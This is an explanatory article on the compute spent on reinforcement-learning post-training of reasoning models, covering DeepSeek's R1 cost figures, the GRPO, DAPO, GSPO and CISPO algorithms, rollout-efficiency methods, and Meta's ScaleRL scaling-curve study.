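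The error came mostly from the number of rollouts. Epoch AI estimated compute by multiplying the number of updates, questions per update, rollouts per question, tokens per rollout, active parameters, and 8 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek's first paper on R1 did not give the batch size, so Epoch AI used 1,024 questions and 64 rollouts per question, from an earlier DeepSeek project, and called this its biggest source of uncertainty. The actual figures were 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. Epoch AI therefore assumed 524 million rollouts in total, about 100 times too many.

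| Basis for R1-Zero's RL | FLOP | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's assumed rollouts | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 20% |
| Reported hours at full 16-bit speed | 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 12% |
| Reported rollouts, at Epoch AI's 4,000 tokens each | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.2% |
| Reported GPU-hours | – | 3.8% |

The estimate in the third row is probably somewhat low because rollouts became longer late in the run, but the share would stay below 1% even if they averaged 10,000 tokens. As with Olmo 3, RL took a much larger share of GPU-hours than of FLOP. The implied utilization is at most a few percent, whereas Epoch AI had thought even 5% unrealistically low. This second error partly offset the first, so Epoch AI's cost estimate of $1 million was only about five times the $202,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero.

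Waiting for long rollouts probably explains much of the low utilization. In each round, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts and then made 16 updates from them, which works out to 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to users, one rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes. Many chips may have been mostly idle while the last few rollouts finished. DeepSeek predicted several tokens at once, partly to shorten this wait.

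### What the $294,000 leaves out

Besides R1-Zero's run, the total includes 41,000 GPU-hours for R1 itself and 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning examples. Its largest omission is the base model, V3, whose full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at the same $2 an hour, so a developer starting from nothing would have paid roughly 20 times the reported $294,000. Even the $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that outside estimates of V3's actual cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

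DeepSeek's total also leaves out its experiments, including its first trials of its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips. If such work took 90% of DeepSeek's RL GPU-hours, about the same share as the Olmo team's, RL used closer to 1.5 million GPU-hours in all, more than half as many as V3's pretraining run. DeepSeek may well have used fewer, since it did at least some of its testing on the smaller model.

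The cost of data is harder to estimate. DeepSeek had to collect problems with reliable answers, write programs to check answers, and train two further models to score helpfulness and safety, one on 66,000 pairs of answers and the other on 106,000 labelled responses. Salaries are also not counted.

The low figure does show how little a developer needed to add once it had a strong base model. The final runs used 512 chips, a quarter of V3's cluster, for less than 12 days in total. Few chip controls could prevent a run that small. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued at the time that RL was cheap for every developer because it was new, which implies that later gains would cost more.

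### A larger share and a shortage of chips

DeepSeek's later spending fits that expectation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on its December 2025 model, puts the RL budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. If this means 10% of the GPU-hours in V3's original pretraining run, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for R1. The wording allows other readings, and it is unclear whether the budget includes the specialist models that DeepSeek trained with RL in six fields and then used as teachers.

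DeepSeek found that performance kept improving as it extended the RL budget, and it expected a larger budget to bring further gains. It also listed insufficient post-training compute as one of three reasons open models were falling behind closed ones. It used part of the new budget on tasks that R1's training had largely left out, including nearly 25,000 software problems from real projects.

V3.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on several reasoning tests, though often with longer answers. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 93.1% with 16,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5 scored 94.6% with 13,000. A variant called Speciale, trained with a weaker length penalty, reached 96.0% but used 23,000. DeepSeek thus got part of its performance by using more inference compute. The company acknowledged that it had used fewer total training FLOP than the leading closed models.

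DeepSeek pretrained its next flagship, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, three times as much as V3's pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes pretraining and the later stages in detail but gives no new figure for RL's share.

That share would now be harder to define. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with RL, then replaced the final stage of mixed RL with a form of distillation in which the final model generates its own rollouts and the specialists supply probabilities for every possible next token at each position. This provides far more information than one pass-or-fail reward per rollout. Generating the rollouts still takes compute, so counting only conventional RL would understate the compute used for this kind of training.

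DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. Baptista reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the company blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for the model's limited service and for a price up to 12 times that of the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek expected large systems built with Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to ease the shortage in the second half of the year. The South China Morning Post noted that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

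DeepSeek had not made the promised price cut by August. Instead, when it released the finished V4-Pro, it raised the price of a million output tokens from 6 yuan to 27 at peak hours and 13.5 at other times, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026). In November, users of the free service began to run into daily limits, which DeepSeek attributed to busy servers, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026).

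These complaints concern chips for serving users, and DeepSeek has not said whether the same shortage limits its RL. Serving and RL could easily compete for chips, since generating rollouts is also inference. DeepSeek built V4's rollout system so that more urgent jobs on its cluster can interrupt it. The system saves each token as the model generates it, so interrupted rollouts can resume.

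## Chinese labs' compute-saving algorithms: GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, an RL algorithm it had published a year earlier. Three other Chinese teams followed with their own algorithms in 2025: DAPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University in March, CISPO from MiniMax in June, and GSPO from Alibaba's Qwen team in July. An RL algorithm can reduce the compute each update takes, the number of updates, or the memory the chips need. The clearest measured savings are in the number of updates. DAPO and CISPO each matched an earlier method's score with about half as many. The GRPO and GSPO teams gave no overall figure for savings. Better rollout systems and more efficient ways of handling long texts have saved at least as much in some cases. American chip controls affect all these developers, but that alone doesn't show that the controls caused the work.

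### GRPO: an average in place of a second network

The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains the language model alongside a second network, called the critic, which estimates at every token of a rollout how much reward to expect from that point. PPO then gives each token an advantage, which is roughly the rollout's actual reward minus the critic's estimate. If the estimate is 0.25 and the actual reward is 1, the advantage is about +0.75.

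*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, raises two problems with the critic. It is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train, because the reward normally arrives only at the last token, but the critic has to make good estimates at every earlier token.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) removes the critic and uses the average reward of a problem's rollouts as the expected reward. For rollout *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*,

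*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare results. If only 1 of the 8 were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. The Olmo team's variant skips this division.

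GRPO needs less memory than PPO. PPO normally needs the current model, the critic, and a frozen reference copy that stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point. GRPO needs only the current model and the reference copy, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The critic is also one of the two networks that PPO trains, and training a model takes far more memory than running it. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter by a common rule of thumb, so a critic as large as DeepSeek-V3 would need nearly 11 terabytes, enough to fill more than 130 of the H800 chips that DeepSeek used.

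Removing the critic saves a smaller share of training time than of FLOP. For each token, a critic the same size as the model adds at least 6 FLOP per parameter to the 8 that generation and training already take, so removing it cuts FLOP by over 40%. But most of the time in RL is spent generating text, which the critic doesn't do. If generation takes 70% of each step and the critic accounts for half of the rest, removing it shortens the step by only 15%.

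GRPO also requires extra compute, because it needs several rollouts of every problem to calculate an average. DeepSeek used 64 per problem in its first experiments and 16 for R1-Zero. *DeepSeekMath* says that GRPO significantly reduces training resources but gives no percentage, so its net effect on compute is much less certain than its saving in memory.

### Groups that teach nothing

A group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong produces no update, because every reward equals the group's mean. This happens more often as the model improves. With 16 rollouts per problem, a model that succeeds 50% of the time almost never produces a uniform group, but at a 95% success rate, 44% of groups are entirely correct. Very hard problems also waste rollouts. At a 2% success rate, 72% of groups are entirely wrong.

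*DAPO* (2025) deals with this through dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and keeps generating until the batch is full of mixed ones. If 44% of groups are uniform, filling a batch of 512 takes about 914 problems, so each update needs nearly 80% more rollouts. Plain GRPO would stop at 512 problems and learn from only about 287 of them. Both methods generate the same number of rollouts per useful group, so dynamic sampling mainly helps by giving every update a full batch of useful groups, which makes training steadier and reduces the number of updates.

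The DAPO team found that the extra rollouts barely affected total training time, and the model reached a given score sooner. The team attributes this to spare time on the chips, which can generate additional short rollouts when they all have to wait for the longest ones in a batch. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that dynamic sampling increases computation. The extra computation should matter more on a system that already keeps its chips busy.

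A developer can also avoid many wasted groups by testing the problems before training, as the Olmo team did. For its M1 model, MiniMax had a strong reasoning model attempt each maths problem ten times, and dropped problems that were too easy or that it never solved. Testing beforehand takes less compute than testing during training, but the selection goes out of date as the model being trained improves.

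### Several updates from one batch

Chips generate rollouts most efficiently in large batches, but a model usually learns more from many small updates than from one large one. Developers therefore split each batch and update the model on one part at a time. DAPO made 16 updates from each batch, as R1-Zero had. By the second update, the model already differs from the version that wrote the rollouts. PPO and GRPO correct for this with an importance ratio for each token:

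ρ = token's probability under the current model ÷ its probability under the model that wrote it

If a token's probability has risen from 10% to 12%, ρ is 1.2. A ratio far from 1 means that the rollout is a poor guide to the current model's behaviour. For each token, PPO and GRPO therefore maximise

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

Here *A* is the advantage, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token in a successful rollout stops affecting the updates once its probability has risen by 20%.

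This limit is much stricter for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The DAPO team found that the model's rollouts soon became nearly identical, so the model had few new approaches to learn from. The team raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8.

The team tested its changes on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, by adding them one after another to plain GRPO. The table shows pass@1 on the 2024 AIME.

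| Change, in order of addition | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore rollouts that reach the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise rollouts gradually as they near the length limit | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | 50% |

Nine of the 20 points came from handling overlong rollouts better. By default, training penalised any rollout that ran out of space, even if its reasoning was sound, which gave the model misleading feedback. GRPO also averages over the tokens in each rollout first, so each token in a rambling 10,000-token failure counts a tenth as much as each token in a 1,000-token failure. Weighting all tokens equally fixes this. It added only one point, but it made training more stable and kept rollouts from growing for no benefit. The team added the changes one after another, so a different order might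 have divided the gains differently.

DeepSeek had earlier applied the R1-Zero method to the same base model and reached 47%. DAPO passed that score with half as many updates, but it may have used more than half the compute because it generates extra rollouts for each update. The two teams also used different training problems. The rise from 30% to 50% is a cleaner test of the recipe because the DAPO team ran both versions itself.

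### GSPO: one ratio for the whole rollout

Long GRPO runs sometimes collapse. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that a collapse is often irreversible, even after returning to an earlier version of the model and retuning the settings. A collapse late in training can waste most of the run's compute.

The Qwen team blames the token-level importance ratios. These are a standard statistical correction, but they work by averaging over many samples, and a rollout contains only one token at each position. Each ratio is therefore mostly noise, which accumulates over thousands of tokens. In failed rollouts, the formula also sets no upper limit on a token's ratio, so a few tokens can have a very large influence.

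GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) calculates one ratio for the whole rollout. If *y* is a rollout of *T* tokens,

*s* = (probability of *y* under the current model ÷ probability of *y* under the model that wrote it)<sup>1/*T*</sup>

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO uses *s* in place of ρ in the formula above, and it keeps or drops each rollout as a whole. If one token in a 10,000-token rollout doubles in probability and the rest don't change, that token's ratio is 2, but *s* rises only to about 1.00007. GSPO therefore needs much tighter limits. The Qwen team allowed *s* to fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO.

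The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. In a 48-layer Qwen model, each update changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text. Token probabilities then jumped even when the model's overall behaviour had hardly changed. The team's previous fix, Routing Replay, stored the original choice of experts and reused it during the update. This took extra memory and communication between chips, and GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay.

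GSPO may also save some compute per update. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model give slightly different probabilities for the same token, so developers usually recalculate them with the training software. Small errors matter less in GSPO because it averages over a whole rollout. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could skip the recalculation, but they do not measure the saving.

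In the main experiment in "Group Sequence Policy Optimization", GSPO beat GRPO in mathematics and programming with the same training compute and the same number of problems, even though GRPO was helped by Routing Replay. The paper shows this in curves and doesn't state a ratio. GSPO also learned faster despite discarding about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, which the paper presents as evidence that much of GRPO's signal was noise. Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

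Later work casts doubt on parts of this explanation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same type with and without GSPO's ratios, clipping whole rollouts in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit may come from the clipping. This was a preliminary test on one model and one set of maths problems.

Routing Replay also remained in use. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a version that records the experts chosen during generation, and found that it was more stable than GSPO and performed better overall. Two months later, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) still treated replay as a way to stabilise mixture-of-experts training.

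Because GSPO treats a rollout as one unit, it can't distinguish a good step from a bad one within that rollout, as *HISPO* (2026) notes. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that GSPO's tight limits can slow learning. Other developers have still adopted it. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model whose developers chose GSPO partly because it suits mixture-of-experts models.

### CISPO: keeping the rare tokens

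MiniMax found a different problem with clipping. When it applied GRPO to its own base model, the model failed to develop long chains of thought. The company traced this to the clipping of words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning. The base model rarely wrote these words, so even a small absolute rise in their probability produced a large ratio of new to old probability. GRPO then excluded them from training after the first of the 16 updates from each batch. MiniMax tried DAPO's higher limit and found it less effective in this setting.

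CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling) limits how much each token counts but never removes it. The gradient is the change to the parameters that would make a token more likely. The two algorithms multiply each token's gradient by different weights:

GRPO: ρ × *A* inside the limits, and 0 once clipping applies

CISPO: clip(ρ) × *A*, always

If the probability of "Wait" rises from 1% to 2% during the first update, its ratio is 2, and GRPO excludes it from the other 15 updates in successful rollouts. With an upper limit of 1.5, CISPO would still use it, with a weight of 1.5. CISPO's clipping makes the estimate slightly biased, but MiniMax accepts this in order to use every token.

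*MiniMax-M1* (2025) compares CISPO with GRPO and DAPO on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in the DAPO experiments, with the same maths problems. CISPO scored higher than both after the same number of updates and matched DAPO's score with half as many. MiniMax kept dynamic sampling in CISPO, so this comparison probably reflects compute better than DAPO's comparison with R1-Zero does, though rollout lengths may still have differed.

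CISPO's benefit should depend on how many updates a developer makes from each batch. With only one, every ratio is 1, so clipping would not drop any tokens and CISPO would have no advantage.

### What MiniMax's $534,700 covers

MiniMax used CISPO to train M1, a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active for each token. The company reports that the full RL run took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is 258,000 GPU-hours at an implied price of $2.07 an hour, close to the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for R1.

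M1's RL therefore took about 1.8 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's reported total for R1, despite the newer algorithm. M1 scored higher than the original R1 on the 2024 AIME (86.0% against 79.8%) and at repairing real software (56.0% against 49.2%), but slightly lower on GPQA Diamond. MiniMax also trained M1 on harder software tasks and let it write up to 80,000 tokens, so comparing the two GPU-hour totals can't isolate the effect of CISPO.

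The $534,700 excludes the cost of preparing the base model. Before RL, MiniMax continued pretraining an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, code, books and other reasoning-rich material. By the usual rule, that took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than half as much as V3's pretraining. If MiniMax's chips ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's, this stage would have cost around $3.3 million, six times as much as the RL.

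In its announcement, MiniMax said the RL had cost an order of magnitude less than it first expected. It credited CISPO and a form of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, that needs less compute. CISPO needed half as many updates as DAPO in the test between them, and the new attention cut the FLOP for a 100,000-token rollout to a quarter of R1's. Together these would give an eightfold saving at that length, but M1's rollouts stopped at 80,000 tokens and most were presumably shorter, so the real saving over a DAPO run on an R1-style model was probably well below eightfold.

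### Keeping the chips busy

In a synchronous system, chips sit idle until the longest rollout in a batch finishes, as many probably did in R1-Zero's run. In an asynchronous system, some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the model. *Relax* (2026), which describes one such system, credits an earlier one, AReaL, with speeding up training by up to 2.77 times. Asynchronous training saves GPU-hours but not FLOP, since the chips do the same arithmetic with less idle time.

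Z.ai used this approach to train GLM-5 on long software and search tasks. Generation and training ran on separate chips, and the system sent new parameters to the generating chips after a fixed number of updates. The disadvantage is that one long rollout can contain text from several versions of the model. *GLM-5* (2026) explains that tracking the exact probabilities would have meant storing many old versions. Z.ai instead used the probabilities recorded during generation, which also avoided the extra pass that other systems use to recalculate them. It ignored tokens whose importance ratio had moved too far and discarded rollouts that began too many versions ago. *Thomson*'s developers accepted rollouts up to five versions old. How a system handles importance ratios matters more in asynchronous training because more of the data is out of date.

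A developer can also save unfinished rollouts and resume them later. *KLong* (2026) trained agents on very long tasks and found that rollouts all reached the time limit together, then queued for scoring while the generating chips sat idle. It used the idle chips to start the next round and carried any unfinished rollouts into the round after that.

DeepSeek went further with its September 2026 model, V4.1-Flash, using asynchronous generation for nearly all of its RL. Generation and training take turns on the same chips, so DeepSeek doesn't have to divide the chips between them in advance. The system starts another problem as soon as enough rollouts finish, whichever problems they come from. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that rollout efficiency improved substantially but gives no figure.

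Labs also save compute by shortening the slowest rollouts. MiniMax found that some rollouts fell into endless repetition, so it stopped any that produced 3,000 tokens in a row, each with a probability above 99%. For GLM-5, Z.ai generated rollouts with 8-bit numbers and had the model predict several tokens at once, which helps most when only a few long rollouts are left.

Agents create another kind of waste because they call tools many times within one task. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens in each of 50 turns and the system reprocesses the whole history every turn, it processes 2.55 million tokens instead of 100,000. Z.ai avoided this by sending all the requests from one rollout to the same group of chips, which had already stored the results of processing the earlier tokens.

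### Cheaper long rollouts

In a standard model, attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total compute for attention grows with the square of the text's length. This matters more in RL than in most pretraining because rollouts are so long. In seven of every eight layers, M1 uses a method that needs the same compute per token however long the text gets. MiniMax calculated that M1 needed less than half of R1's FLOP at 64,000 tokens and about a quarter at 100,000. These figures are theoretical and don't include idle time.

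DeepSeek's V4 models compress the record of earlier tokens and use only selected parts of it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. For V4.1-Flash, increasing the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the FLOP per new token by only a quarter.

These designs also save memory. To avoid repeating work, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in its KV cache. V4-Pro's cache at a million tokens is a tenth the size of V3.2's. V4.1-Flash stores about 890 bytes per token in its main cache, so a 100,000-token rollout takes about 89 megabytes. Smaller caches let a chip generate more rollouts at once, which raises utilization because the chip uses the model's parameters for all of those rollouts each time it reads them.

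DeepSeek also generated V4's rollouts with most of the model's parameters in 4-bit precision, so the parameters took up less memory and were faster to read. It had trained the model to tolerate the lower precision.

Designs that save compute can make RL less stable. At first M1's rewards did not rise, because its generation and training software computed different probabilities for the same tokens. MiniMax fixed this by using higher precision in the last layer. Z.ai had similar trouble with GLM-5, which looks up only 2,048 earlier tokens at a time. Fast routines for selecting those tokens could pick different ones from one run to the next, and performance fell drastically within a few updates. Z.ai switched to a slightly slower routine that always picked the same ones.

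### How far the savings add up

The table separates the savings by type. A dash means that the method has no clear effect.

| Method | Compute or time per update | Updates needed | Memory | Developers' measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No critic to train, but more rollouts per problem | – | One large network fewer | None |
| DAPO | More rollouts | Fewer | No reference copy | Passed R1-Zero's method with half the updates |
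| GSPO | May avoid one pass over each rollout | Fewer, with less risk of collapse | No stored expert choices | Better scores at equal compute |
| CISPO | – | Fewer | – | Matched DAPO with half the updates |
| Asynchronous rollouts | Less idle time | Possibly more, because data is older | – | Up to 2.77 times faster (AReaL) |
| Cheaper attention | Fewer FLOP in long rollouts | – | Smaller cache | 25% of R1's FLOP at 100,000 tokens (M1) |

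Savings in different columns can in principle multiply, so a run with half the updates and half the time per update takes a quarter of the GPU-hours. Within a column, savings often overlap. DAPO, GSPO and CISPO all change how GRPO clips, so a developer can't simply add up their gains. Dynamic sampling and asynchronous generation both use time that chips would otherwise spend waiting, so using one reduces the savings from the other.

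Most of the algorithm results also come from the developers' own tests, on one or two models of about 30 billion parameters. They show how quickly a model reaches a certain score, but not the highest score it can reach. Khatri and colleagues later compared these maximum scores independently.

The newer algorithms haven't displaced GRPO. DeepSeek still used it for the specialist models behind V4, with settings close to its earlier ones, and Z.ai based GLM-5's reasoning training on a modified version. Like DeepSeek with V4, Z.ai finished with a form of distillation, using earlier versions of the model as teachers. Because a teacher gives feedback on every token, Z.ai no longer needed a group of rollouts to calculate an average, so it reduced the number per problem from 32 to 1 in that stage.

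DeepSeek deliberately introduced no new training algorithm for V4.1-Flash. It attributes nearly all the gains from this stage to larger and more varied sets of tasks that software can check, and considers work on these tasks far more productive at present than work on algorithms. DeepSeek didn't publish a controlled comparison to support this, but it had considerable experience with both kinds of work.

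Developers have also used rollouts that need less compute to do more RL. R1-Zero's run generated about 5 million rollouts on 512 chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve training jobs that together processed more than 80 million rollouts, on a system with up to 8,576 chips for generation and 1,920 for training.

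## Meta's ScaleRL study: predictable curves with different ceilings

Khatri and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, estimated the ceilings of several RL methods, including GRPO, DAPO and CISPO. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours on RL and found that an S-shaped curve fitted to the first half of a stable run predicted the second half well. Different training recipes levelled off at different pass rates. The team's own recipe, ScaleRL, had the highest ceiling of the five they compared, a pass rate of 61% on maths problems kept out of training. That ceiling probably depends more on the model and the set of problems than on RL itself. The team raised it by using a larger model, and later studies raised similar ceilings with new problems or more worked solutions.

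### Fitting a curve to a run

Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose answers a program could check. The team took the problems from a public set of about 53,000 and held out 1,000 for testing. Every 100 updates, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve.

A test of a single design choice took about 4,000 GPU-hours. For the more promising versions, the team trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, fitted a curve to the first 8,000 and compared its forecast with the rest. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero, but on newer chips and for a far smaller model. The fitted formula is

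gain = (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub> ÷ *C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*C* is the RL compute used so far, and the gain is the rise in the pass rate since RL began. *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling, so *A* − *R*<sub>0</sub> is the largest possible gain. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

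Suppose a developer's model starts at 25%, with a ceiling of 61%, a midpoint of 2,500 GPU-hours and *B* = 2. The possible gain is 36 percentage points.

- At 2,500 GPU-hours, the developer has half the gain and scores 43%.
- At 5,000, *C*<sub>mid</sub> ÷ *C* is ½ and its square is ¼, so the developer has 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of the gain and scores 54%.
- At 25,000, the developer has 99% of the gain and scores just under 61%.

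Another tenfold increase, to 250,000 GPU-hours, would add about a third of a point. With *B* = 1, the curve approaches its ceiling more slowly, reaching 67% of the gain at twice the midpoint and 91% at ten times the midpoint.

The forecasts closely matched the later results, but the test was easier than it sounds because most of the gain came early. On the standard ScaleRL curve, the model has made 90% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. In the longest run, the fitted curve reaches 93% of the gain halfway through and 98% at the end. The last 50,000 GPU-hours therefore added at most 3 percentage points, while the fitted ceilings of three identical runs varied by up to 1.5 points either way. The match does show that training stayed stable for a very long time, unlike in many RL runs.

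### Ceilings and speed

ScaleRL combines existing methods. It uses CISPO with asynchronous rollouts, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, and rules for dropping problems the model can no longer learn from. The team compared it with its own versions of four published recipes: DeepSeek's GRPO, DAPO, MiniMax's CISPO recipe, and the recipe for Magistral, a model from the French developer Mistral. These versions weren't exact copies. For DAPO, the team replaced dynamic sampling with a larger batch, because resampling left some chips idle. The GRPO run became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit.

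Khatri and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that a developer can't fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer. Their clearest example is numerical precision in the model's last layer, which MiniMax had raised in M1 to correct mismatched probabilities. In one comparison, using 32-bit numbers in that layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO's or GSPO's also raised the ceiling by a large margin.

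Those tests added one change at a time to a weaker recipe. When the team started from the full ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time, the ceilings all stayed within the 0.02 margin of error, even with lower precision or DAPO's loss. A low ceiling in these experiments may therefore often come from a fault in training, such as mismatched probabilities, that any of several components can correct. Precision still mattered in the larger model the team tested.

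Most other choices mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. These included how to average over tokens, scale the advantages, and stop overlong rollouts. Switching from CISPO back to DAPO's loss lowered *B* from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, reaching 99% of the possible gain would take about 36% more compute.

It isn't always clear whether a training choice affects the ceiling or the speed. Khatri and colleagues list the choice of training problems among the factors that affect speed, but when they tested that change alone, dropping problems the model already solved 90% of the time raised the ceiling. They also say in one place that asynchronous training barely affects the ceiling, and in another that it is one of the few choices that do affect the ceiling.

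The study also tested the Chinese algorithms independently of their developers. DAPO's ceiling depended on its upper clipping limit, so more compute could not make up for a badly chosen limit. CISPO gave almost the same results across a wide range of limits. GSPO's results also varied little once its limits were roughly right, but the values its developers had published did not work well on Meta's 8B model. Several GSPO runs collapsed partway through, although Alibaba's team had designed the algorithm to prevent such collapses. On a larger model, restarting from an earlier version didn't help.

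### Raising the ceiling with a larger model or longer reasoning

The ceiling rose when the team used a larger model, longer reasoning or larger batches. The last column of the table is calculated from the fitted curves.

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8B run | 0.610 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens, instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
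| Batch size of 2,048, instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 40,000 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 16,000 |

Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, passed the 8B model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. This comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, so it doesn't show that the larger model took less compute overall. It suggests that a developer with a weak base model can't make up the difference just by extending RL.

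With longer rollouts, the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to its ceiling, but the ceiling was 3.5 points higher. As with R1-Zero, some of this gain may come from letting the model write more during the test.

Runs with larger batches also started slowly and finished higher. With smaller batches, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside tests such as AIME had stopped improving. The held-out problems came from the same set as the training problems, so a smooth curve on them doesn't guarantee progress on other tests.

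### How far to trust the curves

The study covers a narrow range of tasks. All the training problems were maths, except in one run that mixed maths with programming. Performance in both subjects followed S-curves in that run, but *B* was 2.05 for maths and 1.09 for programming. The team left agents and multi-turn tasks to future work.

The model also saw each problem about ten times in a 16,000 GPU-hour run, because one pass through the set of some 50,000 problems took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. A run like this measures how much a model can learn from a fixed set of problems, but gives little evidence of how much it could learn from a growing supply.

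The pass rate, like any score capped at 1, must also flatten eventually. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, avoided this problem in experiments with game-playing networks. They compared every pair of trained agents on the same game levels and gave each agent an Elo rating, which is used in chess and has no upper limit. Ratings rose by roughly 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and this trend predicted results with up to 100 times more compute. The average game score was much harder to predict. But in one of the two games, the best network size didn't grow steadily with compute, and the team doubts that scaling laws exist for every RL environment.

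The predicted ceiling also depends on the formula. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that a power law fitted the error rate very closely. Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, so the pass rate would approach 100%. Khatri's team fitted a power law to the first half of its longest run and also got a predicted ceiling of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%. The S-curve predicted 64.5%. Tan's law may hold while a model is still improving quickly and fail near the plateau.

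A good fit early in a run also doesn't prove that a ceiling exists. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the performance of a model trained only on maths stayed closer to a straight line than to an S-curve when its run was nearly doubled. The performance of another model, trained on maths and programming, bent towards a plateau. The paper also shows mathematically that both shapes can closely approximate the same underlying process over a limited range. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study that includes chess models, could not determine the ceiling without much longer runs, so it measured the slope instead.

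Averaging may explain some of the smoothness. In ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026), AI agents worked for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, learning from feedback as they went but without any RL training. Their scores on single tasks jumped, stalled and sometimes fell, but the average over all tasks followed an S-curve almost perfectly. ScaleRL's curves average over 1,000 problems, so they could be smooth even if the model learns each problem suddenly. In the ByteDance data, three other S-shaped formulas fitted nearly as well as the one Meta used, so a close fit is weak evidence for that exact formula or its ceiling.

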